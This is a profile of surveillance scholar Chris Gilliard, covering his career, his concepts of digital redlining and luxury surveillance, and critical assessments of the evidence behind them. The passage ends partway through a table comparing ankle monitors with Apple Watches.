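# Chris Gilliard: from community college English professor to surveillance scholar

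## His career from rhetoric student to full-time researcher

Chris Gilliard is an American writer and scholar of surveillance, the collection of information about people to monitor, sort, influence or control them. He taught college writing for most of his career, longest at Macomb Community College in the Detroit suburbs, and now co-directs a small nonprofit, the Critical Internet Studies Institute. Journalists, law professors and privacy campaigners know him mainly for two ideas, digital redlining and luxury surveillance. Digital redlining, a term he helped to popularise, refers to technology policies and systems that give people worse access, terms or treatment along existing lines of race and class. Luxury surveillance, the subject of his book for MIT Press, is his term for surveillance that people choose, pay for and see as a benefit. He also argues that some technologies should not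 exist at all, which sets him apart from critics who want to make the same products less harmful.

### Training in rhetoric

Gilliard earned a BA in English from the University of Detroit in 1993, then an MA in 2001 and a doctorate in rhetoric and composition in 2003, both from Purdue University in Indiana. The dates come from his *CV*, whose last entry is from October 2019. Rhetoric and composition is the branch of US English departments that studies how words and images persuade and how people learn to write. Its graduate students usually teach first-year writing courses, as Gilliard did at Purdue from 1993 to 1996.

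His dissertation, "Sports, Power and the Black Body", applied the field's methods to images. It examined the visual rhetoric of Black masculinity and how certain ways of presenting Black men create and sustain privilege. His conference papers from those years were on closely related subjects. In November 2000 he spoke on "Black Hypervisibility in Mass Media" at a symposium in Detroit. Hypervisibility is the condition of people whom others watch constantly but see only as a type. In 2005 he gave a paper in New York on the basketball player Tracy McGrady and the iconography of lynching.

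This early work is closely related to his later subject. Scholars of visual rhetoric ask who is looking, what the viewer has learned to see, and how the looking harms the person being watched. Those questions apply to a doorbell camera as well as to a sports broadcast. Gilliard evidently thought his earlier term still fit, because he took the Twitter name @hypervisible.

He taught full courses well before he had his doctorate. The University of Detroit Mercy hired him as an instructor in 1998 and made him an assistant professor in 2000. He stayed until 2005, directed the African American Studies programme for a year, and twice taught a course called "The Black Body", which applied his dissertation's method to digital texts. From 2005 to 2007 he held a visiting post at Michigan State University, where his courses included technical writing and multimedia writing. In 2007 he moved to Macomb,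 first as an instructor and from 2009 as professor of English. The *CV* lists two courses for his twelve years there, Communications I and Communications II.

Some of Gilliard's side projects from his Detroit Mercy years touch on his later subject. Between 1998 and 2000 he sat on the committee that created a degree in "Electronic Critique". He helped plan an experimental secondary school in Grosse Pointe, a Detroit suburb, with attention to what he calls the politics of information control. He also worked on a textbook for a Detroit middle-school writing programme that ended with online identity and "control systems". Gilliard wrote these entries, or at least left them unchanged, after he had become known for writing about surveillance, and people tend to describe old work in terms of their present interests. But the projects predate Twitter, so his interest is probably older than his online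 career.

### The turn to surveillance

In *Through to Thriving* (2025), a podcast series on technology policy, Gilliard told Anika Collier Navaroli that his interest came from growing up Black in Detroit, the scholars he found on Twitter, and a dispute at his college.

As a child in Detroit, Gilliard would walk down the street and hear drivers lock their car doors as he passed. The drivers were always strangers passing through. He describes the click as an audible sign of how other people viewed him, and says it made him feel that he did not belong in his own neighbourhood. He acknowledges that few people would class an electronic lock as surveillance technology, but offers it as a symbol of how devices can alienate people from places where they have every right to be. Much later he found a theory for the feeling in *Dark Matters*, in which the scholar Simone Browne puts anti-Blackness at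 the root of surveillance.

He also grew up shortly after Detroit disbanded a police unit called STRESS, short for "Stop the Robberies, Enjoy Safe Streets". Speaking from memory, he told Navaroli that the unit killed 13 people in a very short time, 12 of them Black. But *Remembering STRESS Victims*, by the University of Michigan's Policing and Social Justice HistoryLab, counts at least 22 people killed between 1971 and 1973, and at least two dozen more wounded. Gilliard may well be remembering a count from the first year, when the unit killed 14 civilians, 12 of them Black.

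He calls STRESS a vice unit, but its official task was to fight street robbery, and most of the deaths happened during its decoy operations. A plainclothes officer would pose as a drunk or a hippie late at night while a backup team waited nearby. The officers then shot men who, according to the police, had tried to rob the decoy. Survivors and witnesses often said the officers had started the trouble. The county prosecutor found every killing but one justified. The exception came in March 1973, after a Black scientist in the police laboratory found hairs from an officer's cat on the knife that the officer claimed to have found at the scene. A jury acquitted the officer, who admitted under oath that he had planted evidence. Gilliard gives the scientist part of the credit for bringing the unit down. The HistoryLab gives more credit to two years of protest and lawsuits, and to the election of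 Coleman Young as mayor in the autumn of 1973. Young abolished the unit in 1974, according to Wayne State University's *Coleman Young's Inauguration*.

Gilliard connects STRESS, a unit that killed people with revolvers, to smart doorbells by arguing that watching Black communities was a large part of the unit's work. The HistoryLab's map gives this some support. Most of the deaths occurred either in the downtown and midtown business districts or along the line between Black and white neighbourhoods. The officers' targets included Black men asking for change or leaving bars after dark, so race, place and time of night were enough to make someone a suspect.

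In his first years on Twitter, he came across scholars who were already discussing these questions in public, including Frank Pasquale, a law professor who writes about secret algorithms, and Safiya Noble, who studies racism in search engines. At Macomb, he campaigned against a content filter on the campus network that was blocking his students' research. The *CV* dates his "legal and union engagement" with the college's surveillance and privacy policies to 2011. That year he also began to bring together about 25 educators, school technology managers and lawyers to discuss privacy and data in schools. His first listed talks on digital redlining were in the autumn of 2015.

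### What he means by privacy and surveillance

When Navaroli asked him to define privacy, Gilliard said that people rarely asked him this and that he had borrowed his answer from sava saheli singh, a fellow surveillance scholar with whom he gave a joint keynote in 2019. In singh's definition, privacy is the right and agency of a person or community to reasonably avoid scrutiny of their body, data or property. The word "agency" matters because a right to refuse is of little use to an employee who would lose their job for using it. The word "community" matters because a neighbourhood can come under scrutiny even when no resident has agreed to anything or been singled out.

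Gilliard uses "surveillance" more narrowly than its dictionary definition. In UVA Law's *Gilliard*, a recorded talk at the University of Virginia's law school, a student asked whether any surveillance does good, such as monitoring disease. Gilliard said no, but added that he didn't object to tracking diseases and wasn't thinking of that kind of thing. He means systems controlled by powerful, wealthy institutions. He says such systems always find their level, meaning that they end up serving whoever already has power. As an example, he says that wage theft and other white-collar crime far outweigh shoplifting, yet nobody trains cameras on the people responsible.

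The narrower usage makes his position easier to defend because it excludes the most obvious counterexample. As evidence for the rest, he says that police body cameras have helped some people seek justice, but that officers have found many ways around them. He also told the law students that if cameras worked, Britain would be the safest place in the world. This argument is weaker, because a country can have many cameras and more crime than its neighbours, and still have less crime than it would have had without them.

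### An audience from a community college

Until 2022, Gilliard did all of this while teaching ten courses a year in a full-time job. The number astonished his host in Virginia. Gilliard replied that he had thought it was normal, and had only noticed how much he was working once he stopped.

Gilliard first found an audience in education. From 2015, his *CV* lists many talks at conferences on digital teaching and educational technology, along with a two-day visit to Microsoft Research in November 2016 and articles in *EDUCAUSE Review* and *The Chronicle of Higher Education*. He then published in general magazines, first *Real Life* in 2018 and then *Fast Company* in 2019. In October 2019, he was an invited expert at a meeting in Los Angeles with the United Nations' special rapporteur on racism.

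Twitter brought his ideas to a much wider audience. He read widely every day, using a news feed and keyword alerts, and posted links with a dry comment. Some of the comments became slogans. The best known, "every future imagined by a tech company is worse than a previous iteration", is available on a T-shirt, though he says he makes no money from it. He credits the account with leading to his testimony to Congress, his television appearances to discuss video doorbells, and his commissions from *Wired* and *The Atlantic*.

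He also had some help from inside Twitter. Navaroli, who worked there at the time, recalls that she and her colleagues were troubled by how often verification, the badge that marked an account as notable, went to white men who knew somebody on the staff. She believes Gilliard was one of the people she helped get verified, in about 2020, and he confirmed it.

In mid-September 2021, *The Washington Post* published a profile of Gilliard by Will Oremus. The Benton Institute included it in its daily digest as *Chris Gilliard, a Detroit community college professor, is fighting Silicon Valley’s surveillance* (2021). Deadline Detroit, a local news site, also picked it up, putting his Twitter following at 24,000 and guessing that most of its readers had never heard of him. The profile nearly did not run because Gilliard would not let the newspaper photograph his face, and the negotiation was difficult.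 He also refuses to show his face for podcasts and television. He reasons that he is in a position to say no, and that each refusal makes it easier for someone else to refuse.

The *Post* emphasized that he was an outsider. His job and degrees fit that description, but by then he had testified to Congress and, if the most likely dates are right, held a fellowship at Harvard.

He told Navaroli that he left Twitter on the day Elon Musk acquired it, in October 2022. He expected the site to amplify right-wing narratives and could not in good conscience stay. With Kishonna Gray, a scholar of race and digital media, he wrote an essay for *Wired* whose title he recalls as "Digital Migration is Nothing New for Black Folks". The title places the departure from Twitter within a longer history of Black people moving on. However, his host in Virginia was still directing students to @hypervisible on Twitter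 after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after Musk's purchase. Perhaps the account stayed up after he stopped using it.

Gilliard disagrees with people on the left who argue that progressives should stay on the platform and contest it. He thinks they misunderstand how it now works, because changes to the site mean that nobody with his politics could build a following there as he did. He has moved to Bluesky, which he considers a better alternative for now, though he concedes that it has far less reach. By the time he left, he had his contacts at the magazines and two years of funding, so the move hurt him less than it would have hurt an unknown teacher.

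### Two fellowships

The first of his two fellowships was at the Shorenstein Center on Media, Politics and Public Policy, part of the Harvard Kennedy School. Judging from scattered biographies, he most likely began in 2020 or early 2021 and finished in 2022 or soon after. The *CV* does not list the fellowship, so he probably started after October 2019. Notes to an episode of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us* from about April 2021 describe him as a visiting research fellow who also teaches at Macomb. His biography among the Social Science Research Council's 2022 fellows still lists him at Harvard. A later Carnegie Council note, which calls him a Just Tech fellow, describes the Shorenstein fellowship as past.

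The post gave him a Harvard affiliation and brought him into the center's Technology and Social Change project, which the sociologist Joan Donovan directed. He kept teaching while he held it, and none of these biographies mentions a stipend.

The second fellowship changed his working life. On 15 June 2022 the Social Science Research Council, an independent nonprofit that funds research, named him one of six inaugural Just Tech Fellows, chosen from 600 applicants. According to the Ford Foundation's *The Just Tech Fellowship Names Its Inaugural Class* (2022), each fellow would receive at least $250,000 over two years with no restrictions on its use, plus money for necessities such as healthcare. Thirty-five reviewers read the applications, and a committee of nine made the final choice. The committee included Donovan, who had directed the project that hosted Gilliard at Harvard. It is unclear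 from the announcement whether she took part in the decision on him, and with so many other readers involved, her presence proves little about her influence.

Gilliard proposed a taxonomy of new surveillance technologies. According to SSRC's *Chris Gilliard*, he planned to interview people in the communities these technologies affect and consult a range of experts. He would then classify each technology by what information it collects and stores, whom it comes from, and how the technology's makers and operators manage the data. He aimed to help activists, policymakers and engineers assess the risk to marginalised groups and find points to intervene.

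There is no sign that the taxonomy was ever published separately. His SSRC network page still describes it in the future tense, and his later biographies mention the MIT Press book but not the taxonomy. The book was also the project he discussed with the law students in Virginia during the fellowship. He seems to have spent most of the two years on the book, which the unrestricted award allowed.

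He told the Virginia audience that the fellowship let him read, write and think about surveillance more or less exclusively, alongside colleagues who did the same. The date he formally left Macomb is unclear. The June 2022 announcement describes him as a community college professor. In the Virginia talk he said the fellowship had lifted his teaching load, but not whether he had resigned or gone on leave. By November 2025 he was talking about Macomb in the past tense, and said he had been able to spend much of each day reading and writing for about three years. He therefore stopped teaching around 2022 and gave up the post at some point in the next three years.

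### The Critical Internet Studies Institute

After the fellowship, Gilliard became co-director of the Critical Internet Studies Institute with Donovan. She founded it, according to WGBH's *Joan Donovan*, and had left Harvard by then; she is now an assistant professor at Boston University. The institute's *Mission and Vision* lists six people, including the two directors, and states that the institute aims to go beyond criticism by helping journalists, officials and civil society groups build their own ability to withstand misinformation and protect privacy without relying on the technology industry.

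Each director runs a research programme. Donovan's studies what she calls networked incitement, the use of social media by influential figures to organise political violence. Gilliard's, the Luxury Surveillance Lab, tracks how companies try to influence policy, how consumer tracking devices come to seem normal, and how firms such as Apple, Oura and Amazon are trying to turn optional gadgets into essential aids to health care, according to the institute's *Research*. Some of this overlaps with the taxonomy he proposed in 2022, though the lab concentrates on devices that people buy for themselves.

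The two programmes are sometimes in tension. In 2026 the institute published *Refusing Data Centers*, a briefing on the American movement against building data centres. Gilliard has spent years urging people to refuse what technology companies offer them. However, the briefing's summary first discusses incitement against data centres, then presents the briefing as a guide to the movement's networks, influencers and conspiratorial beliefs, which is much closer to Donovan's field than to Gilliard's.

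The institute relies entirely on donations and has no endowment or university backing. It operates under a fiscal sponsor, Aspiration Tech, a registered charity that provides its legal status.

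## Digital redlining, from a filtered campus network to Congress

### The filter at Macomb

Gilliard's best-known idea, digital redlining, began with the content filter at Macomb, software that blocks web pages on a network by keyword, category or address. Many of his students had no internet at home or worked several jobs, he told Navaroli, so they had to study while they were on campus. When the filter blocked a page, many of them could not search again at home that evening, as a student with a good connection could.

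A web filter typically checks a page's address against lists that a vendor has sorted into categories, such as gambling or pornography, and it may also scan for forbidden words. Addresses and words are only rough signs of what a page contains, so a determined user can find a site that is missing from the list, and the filter can block a harmless page that shares a word or an address with a banned one. Gilliard's examples of wrongly blocked material include parts of the Bible, a June Jordan poem and an e.e. cummings poem. His students also could not read *Playboy*'s interview with Jimmy Carter, presumably because the filter blocked the whole magazine.

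Gilliard and Hugh Culik, a colleague at Macomb, examined the wider meaning of these errors in "Digital Redlining, Access, and Privacy", a May 2016 article for Common Sense Education. They describe a school library in the late 1990s where a student's search for "cummings" set off a buzzer at the front desk. She gave up and tried Emily Dickinson, which set it off again. The buzzer humiliated her, but at least she knew her search had been blocked. Their present-day example is Nina, a community college student who wants to write about revenge porn, the sharing of someone's intimate images without consent. Her search brings up a television drama called *Revenge* and little else, so she concludes that the subject is marginal and picks another.

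Gilliard campaigned for the college to reverse its policy. According to his *CV*, he joined its Technology Advisory Committee in September 2015 and was still a member in late 2019. It is unclear whether Macomb ever switched the filter off. The best clue is the college's *Acceptable Use of Information Technology Resources*, which it revised in May 2018, while he sat on the committee. The policy gives faculty members a place on the committee that reviews the rules, so Gilliard seems to have gained a say in them. It bans pornographic material except for "legitimate academic purposes", an exception that would have protected Nina. But the college keeps the right to restrict access and to monitor and record all activity on the network. The policy also calls the network a "non-public forum", a term from US free-speech law for government property where officials have more freedom to limit speech.

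### What the term means and where it came from

Redlining was the twentieth-century US practice of denying loans and investment to neighbourhoods, largely because of race. Gilliard and Culik trace its official form to the National Housing Act of 1934 and to the maps of the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency that colour-coded areas of large cities by how easily residents could borrow. Detroit still has the Birwood Wall, a six-foot barrier that marked the boundary between a Black and a white neighbourhood. Gilliard grew up two miles from 8 Mile, the road along the city's northern edge, where lenders favoured one side of the street and avoided the other. When he asked which students the filter hurt most, he thought he saw the same geographic pattern.

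Digital redlining differs from the digital divide, which *Toward People's Community Control of Technology* (Crooks, 2022) describes as a policy diagnosis from the 1990s, based on the fear that the internet would split the public into digital haves and have-nots. Gilliard and Culik call the digital divide a noun and digital redlining a verb. The divide is a gap that many forces have produced, and redlining is what particular institutions do to produce it. A free laptop would narrow the divide for Nina, but the same filter would still limit her searches. An internet provider once told Gilliard that broadband was unavailable at his downtown loft, when the obstacle was a telephone pole a few feet from where it needed to be. He talked the technician into connecting him, and points out that not everyone could have.

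Algorithmic bias, meaning systematic unfairness in a computer model's output, is a narrower concept than digital redlining. A biased model can be a tool of digital redlining, but so can a list of blocked sites or a cheap journal subscription.

The definition of digital redlining has changed since 2016, when it covered education policies, investment decisions and IT practices that maintain "class boundaries". A year later Gilliard had widened it to technology in general. In his 2019 testimony to Congress, he left out class and described the victims as "already marginalized groups". By March 2021, the version recorded in *Chris Gilliard Visits the Podcast* (Rohrer, 2021) included both class and marginalised groups. These changes matter because evidence about class does not establish a claim about race.

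When Navaroli credited him with coining the term, he corrected her: "I did not invent it." He said he was fairly sure that Jathan Sadowski, who studies the politics of technology, and Astra Taylor, a writer and film-maker, had used it in an article before his own came out. He most likely means their May 2015 magazine article about companies that turn people's online activity into credit scores. His first listed talks on the subject came that autumn. Gilliard and Culik noted that the White House had already recognised the danger in filtering and personalisation, and that civil rights groups had recognised it in broadband access. Their contribution was to look for it in college rules.

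### What 109 college policies showed

They argue that institutions serving poorer students restrict information more, and that these restrictions follow older divisions of class and race and are rarely visible to the people affected. They conclude that routine decisions about access reproduce inequality, whether or not anyone wants them to.

For evidence, Gilliard and Culik examined acceptable use policies, which set out what people may do on a college network. They began with about 30 from community colleges and found a consistent emphasis on prohibited uses, prohibited services and limited privacy. They then interviewed chief information officers from four categories of the Carnegie Classification, the standard scheme for sorting US colleges by their degrees and research, as well as a senior information officer and a digital writing director at two top research universities. Finally, they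 sampled policies from every category, bringing the total reviewed to 109. The more research a university did, the more its policy treated the network as an environment shared by many groups with a stake in it, while colleges that concentrated on job training treated it as a tool for delivering information the college chose.

This is suggestive, but it is evidence about the wording of policies, which may not match how much a college actually blocks. Gilliard and Culik published no counts by type of college and did not explain how they scored a policy's emphasis. They sorted institutions by research activity, so the connection with class depends on the fact that community colleges enrol more working-class students. The article has no figures on race.

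Filters also block too much outside Macomb. In 2014 a student at Northern Illinois University could not open information about the Westboro Baptist Church, a group notorious for its anti-gay pickets, according to FIRE, a free-speech organisation. The ACLU of Michigan's *ACLU Demands Schools Stop Unconstitutional Web Filtering LGBT Content* reported that a filter at Rochester High School, in suburban Detroit, stopped a pupil from reading about gay-straight alliances. These cases count against the claim that restriction increases with poverty, since one institution is a research university and the other is a school in a well-off town.

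A modified version of the argument is stronger. Even if rich and poor institutions filtered equally, poorer students would lose more, because they have fewer other ways to get online. Gilliard and Culik make this point when they explain why research universities rarely notice the problem. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, had a similar worry about gay teenagers who had no internet at home, or none they could safely use. Defending the modified version doesn't require a survey of policies, and the facts about Gilliard's own students support it directly.

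The claim that filtering is hard to see also holds up fairly well. "You often don't know what you're not getting," Gilliard said in Teaching in Higher Ed's *Digital Redlining and Privacy* (2016). However, how visible the filtering is depends on the software. The Rochester pupil received a message that his search had violated the school's acceptable use policy, so he knew what to complain about.

### Cost, security, law and intent

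Colleges have reasons to restrict their networks that are unrelated to social class. Gilliard and Culik concede that filters are essential for stopping malware and child abuse images. When students protested at Northern Illinois, its chief information officer said the university blocked only well-known threats. The College Fix, a student news site, also quoted the university's explanation that it had been slow to adopt standard security practices and was still tuning the system. That explains why the university bought a filter, but it explains why the filter blocked a page about a church only if the cause was a careless setting that nobody had checked.

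Federal law explains more of the web filtering in schools than in colleges. The Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools and public libraries that accept federal internet subsidies to filter certain images, but it does not require this of colleges. College students are mostly adults, and FIRE argues that those at public institutions have full First Amendment rights. Even schools face limits on what they can filter, and in 2012 a federal judge ruled against a Missouri district whose filter systematically blocked sites that supported gay rights. The law does weaken Gilliard and Culik's case on one point. They count bans on peer-to-peer file sharing among the boundaries around community college students, but federal law has required colleges of every type to act against illegal file sharing since 2008.

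Cost is the hardest alternative explanation to dismiss. Gilliard and Culik observe that community college students often get a version of JSTOR, a database of academic journals, with far fewer titles. The obvious reason is that their colleges have less money. Gilliard can reply that his definition includes investment decisions, and that lenders also described redlining as financial prudence. But those lenders used applicants' addresses to turn away people who could have repaid, whereas a college that buys the only package it can afford is not turning anyone away. If this is redlining, the legislators who set the college's budget are doing it, and the term "digital redlining" may obscure their role by directing attention to the IT department.

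Gilliard and Culik's definition of digital redlining does not require intent. They write that it occurs when policymakers and designers consciously decide what is "good enough" for certain populations, and also when people fail to question policy and design. This resembles the distinction in US civil rights law between deliberate discrimination and disparate impact, where a neutral rule does unjustified harm to a protected group. The broad definition suits school internet filters. Education Week (2011) reported that the ACLU's campaign had prompted many schools to change their filtering, which suggests that much of the blocking came from neglect. Still, Gilliard and Culik stress that the original redlining was a conscious policy, so calling something redlining implies that it was deliberate. An administrator who never looked at the default settings has done something different from an official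 who coloured a map by race, even if a student cannot tell whether a site was blocked on purpose.

### From filters to educational technology

In *Pedagogy and the Logic of Platforms* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2017), Gilliard extended the idea of digital redlining to the software that colleges were buying to track and guide students. He applied the term to paywalls around good journals, analytics that predict grades and programs that suggest a major. He also applied it to search ads that showed high-interest loans to people with certain profiles, a practice Google had banned by then. He complained that colleges had begun to copy commercial platforms, which collect data on their users to sort and influence them.

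Much of the article is about consent. He argues that students cannot meaningfully agree to a system when even their teachers do not know how it works, so teachers should ask "What are we signing them up for?" before requiring any platform. In "How Ed Tech Is Exploiting Students," published in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* in April 2018, he called students the "raw material" from which companies develop their products. *The Nation* quoted the phrase in an article on learning management systems, the portals that hold a course's assignments and grades. These systems can record how long a student takes on an assignment and which words she deletes. During the pandemic he objected to remote proctoring, in which companies watch students through their webcams during exams and make them scan their rooms. The AAUP, the main US association of professors, reported his later warning that colleges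 would use the same tools on their staff.

Later research gives his suspicion of predictive analytics some support. *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* examined two models for community college students, one predicting course completion and the other degree completion. Both could lead a college to give fewer resources to at-risk Black students than to white students who were less likely to fail. Students would find it very hard to notice that they had missed out on help. But the researchers could measure the bias, so a college could in principle test for it and correct it. Gilliard usually gives that possibility little weight.

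In July 2018, Gilliard and Culik published "The New Pythagoreans", a long essay about why people trust such predictions. They argue that the promoters of "Big Data" draw their authority from an ancient belief that numbers are more real than the world they describe. The followers of Pythagoras held that whole numbers and their ratios could express everything. Their own theorem disproved this, because a right triangle with two sides of length 1 has a third side of √2, which no ratio of whole numbers can equal. According to legend, the Pythagoreans killed people who revealed the secret. Gilliard and Culik compare this secrecy to that of companies with proprietary algorithms. Their main modern example is Knewton, an educational software firm whose chief executive boasted of collecting 5 to 10 million usable data points per student per day.

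The essay is most useful on how data come to exist. Someone decides which categories to record, a model processes the records, and its output changes what people do and so what they record next. Bias can enter at each stage and carry over into the next round. The mathematics is less reliable. Gilliard and Culik write that Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows arithmetic to be inconsistent, when it shows only that a consistent system of that kind cannot prove its own consistency. A reader raised the point in the comments. The error does not affect their account of data, to which Gödel added little, because a limit on formal proof has no bearing on whether software can predict who will drop out.

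### "Friction-Free Racism" and crime prediction

*Friction-Free Racism*, published in Real Life in October 2018, is more personal. For eight summers Gilliard taught in an engineering outreach programme at a Detroit university, and every year someone on the engineering faculty reprimanded him for using the staff photocopier. Some accused him of lying when he said he was a colleague. He then discusses technologies that assign people to categories, such as facial recognition and Facebook's "ethnic affinity", a label that let advertisers target users by presumed race without asking them. Companies sell these products as a way to remove friction, meaning the awkwardness of dealing with other people. Gilliard thinks the products also remove the moments when discrimination becomes visible.

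Gilliard argues that the insult at the photocopier was useful because he learned from it how the people in that building saw him and how safe he was there. If they had worn glasses that identified strangers, they could have judged him without a word, and he would have learned nothing. He concludes that surveillance technology will make people "more comfortable and protected in their racism".

In the essay, Gilliard also cites a study that complicates this. It found that Airbnb hosts were about 16 per cent less likely to accept guests with African-American names. No single guest could have known why a host refused, but researchers found the pattern by comparing many responses. Digital systems can hide discrimination from the person it harms and still leave records that outsiders can analyse, if the company gives them access or they find another way to get the records.

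The same problem of hidden sorting led Gilliard to predictive policing. In *Crime Prediction Keeps Society Stuck in the Past*, a 2022 *Wired* article, he criticised PredPol, which forecast where crimes would happen, and Chicago's "heat list". He drew on the media scholar Wendy Chun, who argues that such methods "restrict the future to the past". Redlining is a close parallel, because a lender's map was also a forecast, and lenders helped make it come true by withholding credit from a district.

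The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) offers the largest body of evidence. With Gizmodo, its reporters analysed more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions that they had found on an unsecured server. The neighbourhoods with few predictions tended to be whiter and better off, and many went years without one. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims* (2022), called the article "extremely silly and misleading". The pattern alone does not show bias, because an accurate forecast would also be uneven if crime were uneven. To show bias, one would have to compare the predictions with some measure of crime that does not depend on where police patrol or who calls them. But Gilliard's objection applies even to accurate forecasts, because they still send officers to poor districts and do nothing about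 the conditions that lead to crime there.

### Testimony to Congress

On 21 November 2019, Gilliard testified before the House Financial Services Committee's task force on financial technology, at a hearing on the use of big data in finance. In his written statement, *Banking on Your Data*, he argued that lawmakers could not usefully separate financial data from other data. Data brokers collect a vast amount of information. Oracle, for instance, claimed to hold data on billions of purchases from 1,500 retailers. With so much data available, an innocent-looking detail can stand in for race or another protected category, so a lender that never asks about race may still sort people by it.

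He gave the task force two concepts, one of which was digital redlining. His footnote for it cited the article with Culik, but his example was much stronger than a campus filter. Journalists at ProPublica had discovered that advertisers on Facebook could prevent Black people from seeing housing advertisements, which the Fair Housing Act forbids. The word "redlining" fits this case almost exactly, because it involves housing, race and a boundary that its victims cannot see. According to the show notes of Tech Won't Save Us, the US housing department sued Facebook over its housing advertisements in 2019, and the discrimination was still going on in 2020.

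The other concept was predatory inclusion, from the sociologists Louise Seamster and Raphaël Charron-Chénier. It describes offers that give a previously excluded group access, but on terms that undo the benefit. Gilliard's example was Earnin, an app that advances cash and invites users to leave a tip. The suggested tip on a one-week advance of $100 was $9, or about 469 per cent a year if the advance counts as a loan. He was equally scornful of the idea that Google, Facebook and Amazon were moving into banking to help people without bank accounts, which he called "absurd on its face".

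He also attacked the rule that companies may do what they like with data once a customer has agreed. He pointed out that people don't choose to be customers of Experian or the other credit bureaus, and can't leave. He mainly recommended that companies should have to show that a product will not harm consumers before they sell it, as makers of food and drugs do. He opposed letting them certify themselves, and asked for stronger regulators and more power for consumers. He answered the objection that regulation stifles innovation by saying that marginalised people are harmed while companies innovate, and that nobody compensates them afterwards.

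The comparison with drugs is harder to apply than Gilliard acknowledged. A drug trial measures a defined effect against a placebo or an existing treatment. The harm done by a lending app depends on what its users would otherwise have done, and some would have paid an overdraft fee or gone to a payday lender. A regulator who compared Earnin with those alternatives might approve it. Gilliard would object that this treats the borrower's bad options as unavoidable. He preferred the starting assumption of the Princeton sociologist Ruha Benjamin, whom he quoted to the task force, that automated systems "will deepen inequality unless proven otherwise".

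## Luxury surveillance and the work with David Golumbia

Gilliard developed his other well-known idea, luxury surveillance, with David Golumbia, a literary scholar and former software designer. Golumbia was born in Detroit in 1963, according to the wiki entry *David Golumbia*, and taught English at Virginia Commonwealth University from 2010. His first book, *The Cultural Logic of Computation* (2009), attacked what he called computationalism, roughly the faith that computation can explain and improve most of human life. In a short 2016 polemic, he traced Bitcoin's politics to the far right. He died of cancer in September 2023, aged 60. In *Roundup*, a newsletter tribute, Paris Marx (2023) recalled a critic whose criticisms often came early and whom some academics tried to silence.

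Gilliard and Golumbia both came from English departments and treated the technology industry's promises as rhetoric that needed close reading. Both argued on Twitter, though according to De Boever's *In Memoriam*, Golumbia disliked the medium and was soft-spoken in person. They also shared the political view that the public should be able to reject a technology.

### "There Are No Guardrails on Our Privacy Dystopia"

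In late 2017 Gilliard asked his Twitter followers for examples of abuses by technology companies, to make a list that would make teachers more cautious about new software. He started with Facebook, whose friend suggestions had exposed sex workers, and Uber, which had entertained party guests with a live map of its users. He received about 500 replies, and the next year he and Golumbia wrote about them in *There Are No Guardrails on Our Privacy Dystopia* for Motherboard, Vice's technology site.

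They also describe a quiz in which Gilliard asked an audience at the University of Oklahoma whether five stories were true. Nobody rejected any of them, though Gilliard had invented two, one about a genealogy company that bought graveyards for the DNA and one about a designer handbag that destroyed itself after a single outing. He said it was true that Amazon had remotely deleted George Orwell's books from every Kindle, that Uber had worked out which passengers were having one-night stands, and that a college president had proposed predicting which students would fail so that the college could encourage them to drop out.

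The quiz is better evidence of the industry's reputation than of its conduct. Gilliard and Golumbia admit that some of the Twitter replies were rumours, and say that the difficulty of telling rumours from facts is part of their point. But people who are willing to believe anything about technology companies will also believe false claims. Even one of the "true" answers was exaggerated, since Amazon deleted unlicensed editions of two Orwell novels in 2009 and refunded the buyers.

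Gilliard and Golumbia borrow a "law" from the French philosopher Jacques Ellul, that values disappear when power becomes absolute. They apply it to an industry that they think is now limited only by what is technically possible. Yet some of their own examples suggest that public opposition can limit it too. Popular resistance helped to defeat Google Glass, a pair of camera spectacles, and an outcry stopped Peeple, an app for rating other people without their consent. Gilliard and Golumbia call such victories fleeting, because similar products keep returning. They want governments to regulate the companies, and people outside the industry to have a say in what a technology is for before anyone builds it.

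### Cyberlibertarianism

Golumbia spent his last years studying the belief that stood in the way of this. He called it cyberlibertarianism, the view that digital technology is, or should be, "beyond the oversight of democratic governments". He worried most about people who held this view and thought of themselves as left-wing. Marx quotes his argument that such people set out to defend individual freedom online and end up defending Google's right to do as it wishes.

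The University of Minnesota Press published *Cyberlibertarianism* in November 2024, and Gilliard helped present it. In January 2025 he discussed the book with Marx on Tech Won't Save Us, in an episode about how right-wing politics has shaped ideas of the internet.

Reviewers were more critical. Publishers Weekly (2024) found Golumbia persuasive on how businesses use the language of digital rights to fend off regulation, but complained that he often cited no evidence for his claims. *David Golumbia’s Cyberlibertarianism*, a long review in the journal Logos, is much harsher. It objects that Golumbia puts Google, the American Civil Liberties Union and Edward Snowden under one label, and shows that he confused two lawsuits over government surveillance.

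The Logos reviewer also lists "privacy," a concept central to much of Gilliard's work, among the words that Golumbia considered vague cyberlibertarian slogans. Golumbia's main fear was that companies and activists would put technology out of reach of elected governments, while Gilliard often fears what those governments' police will do with it. The two positions are compatible, since one can want a government that is able to restrain Amazon but not free to search Amazon's footage at will. Still, Golumbia's concern supports more government power over technology, while Gilliard's supports limits on how police use it.

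### Luxury and imposed surveillance

The idea began with an offhand comparison Gilliard made online between ankle monitors and Apple Watches and Fitbits. He told the law students in Virginia that he had thought everyone saw the resemblance. He and Golumbia developed the comparison into an argument in *Luxury Surveillance*, published in Real Life in July 2021.

Gilliard and Golumbia contrast luxury surveillance, which people pay for and see as a benefit, with imposed surveillance, which people have to accept but would prefer not to have. "Luxury" mainly describes how buyers see themselves, as powerful and perhaps immune from unwelcome monitoring, rather than the price.

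Luxury surveillance differs from imposed surveillance in whether the person wants the device and whether anyone can make them wear it. Payment does not separate the two, because people on ankle monitors often have to pay fees for them. A single device can belong to both categories, such as a video doorbell, which is a luxury for the householder but imposed on the postman.

Gilliard and Golumbia's clearest example is the airport. A frequent flyer pays for Global Entry, a US government scheme that vets travellers in advance, and experiences the vetting as a privilege. A refugee at the same border has to keep producing papers and may have to wear a tracker. They compare the refugee's position to Orwell's *1984* and the flyer's to Huxley's *Brave New World*, and suggest that the two novels may describe the same society as experienced by different people.

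### The ankle monitor and the Apple Watch

In 2025 Gilliard told Navaroli that an ankle monitor and an Apple Watch are "essentially the same technology". How true that is depends on which feature one compares.

| | Ankle monitor | Apple Watch |
|---|---|---|
| What it collects | Location; on some models also movement or sound | Location, movement, sleep, heart rate, electrocardiograms |
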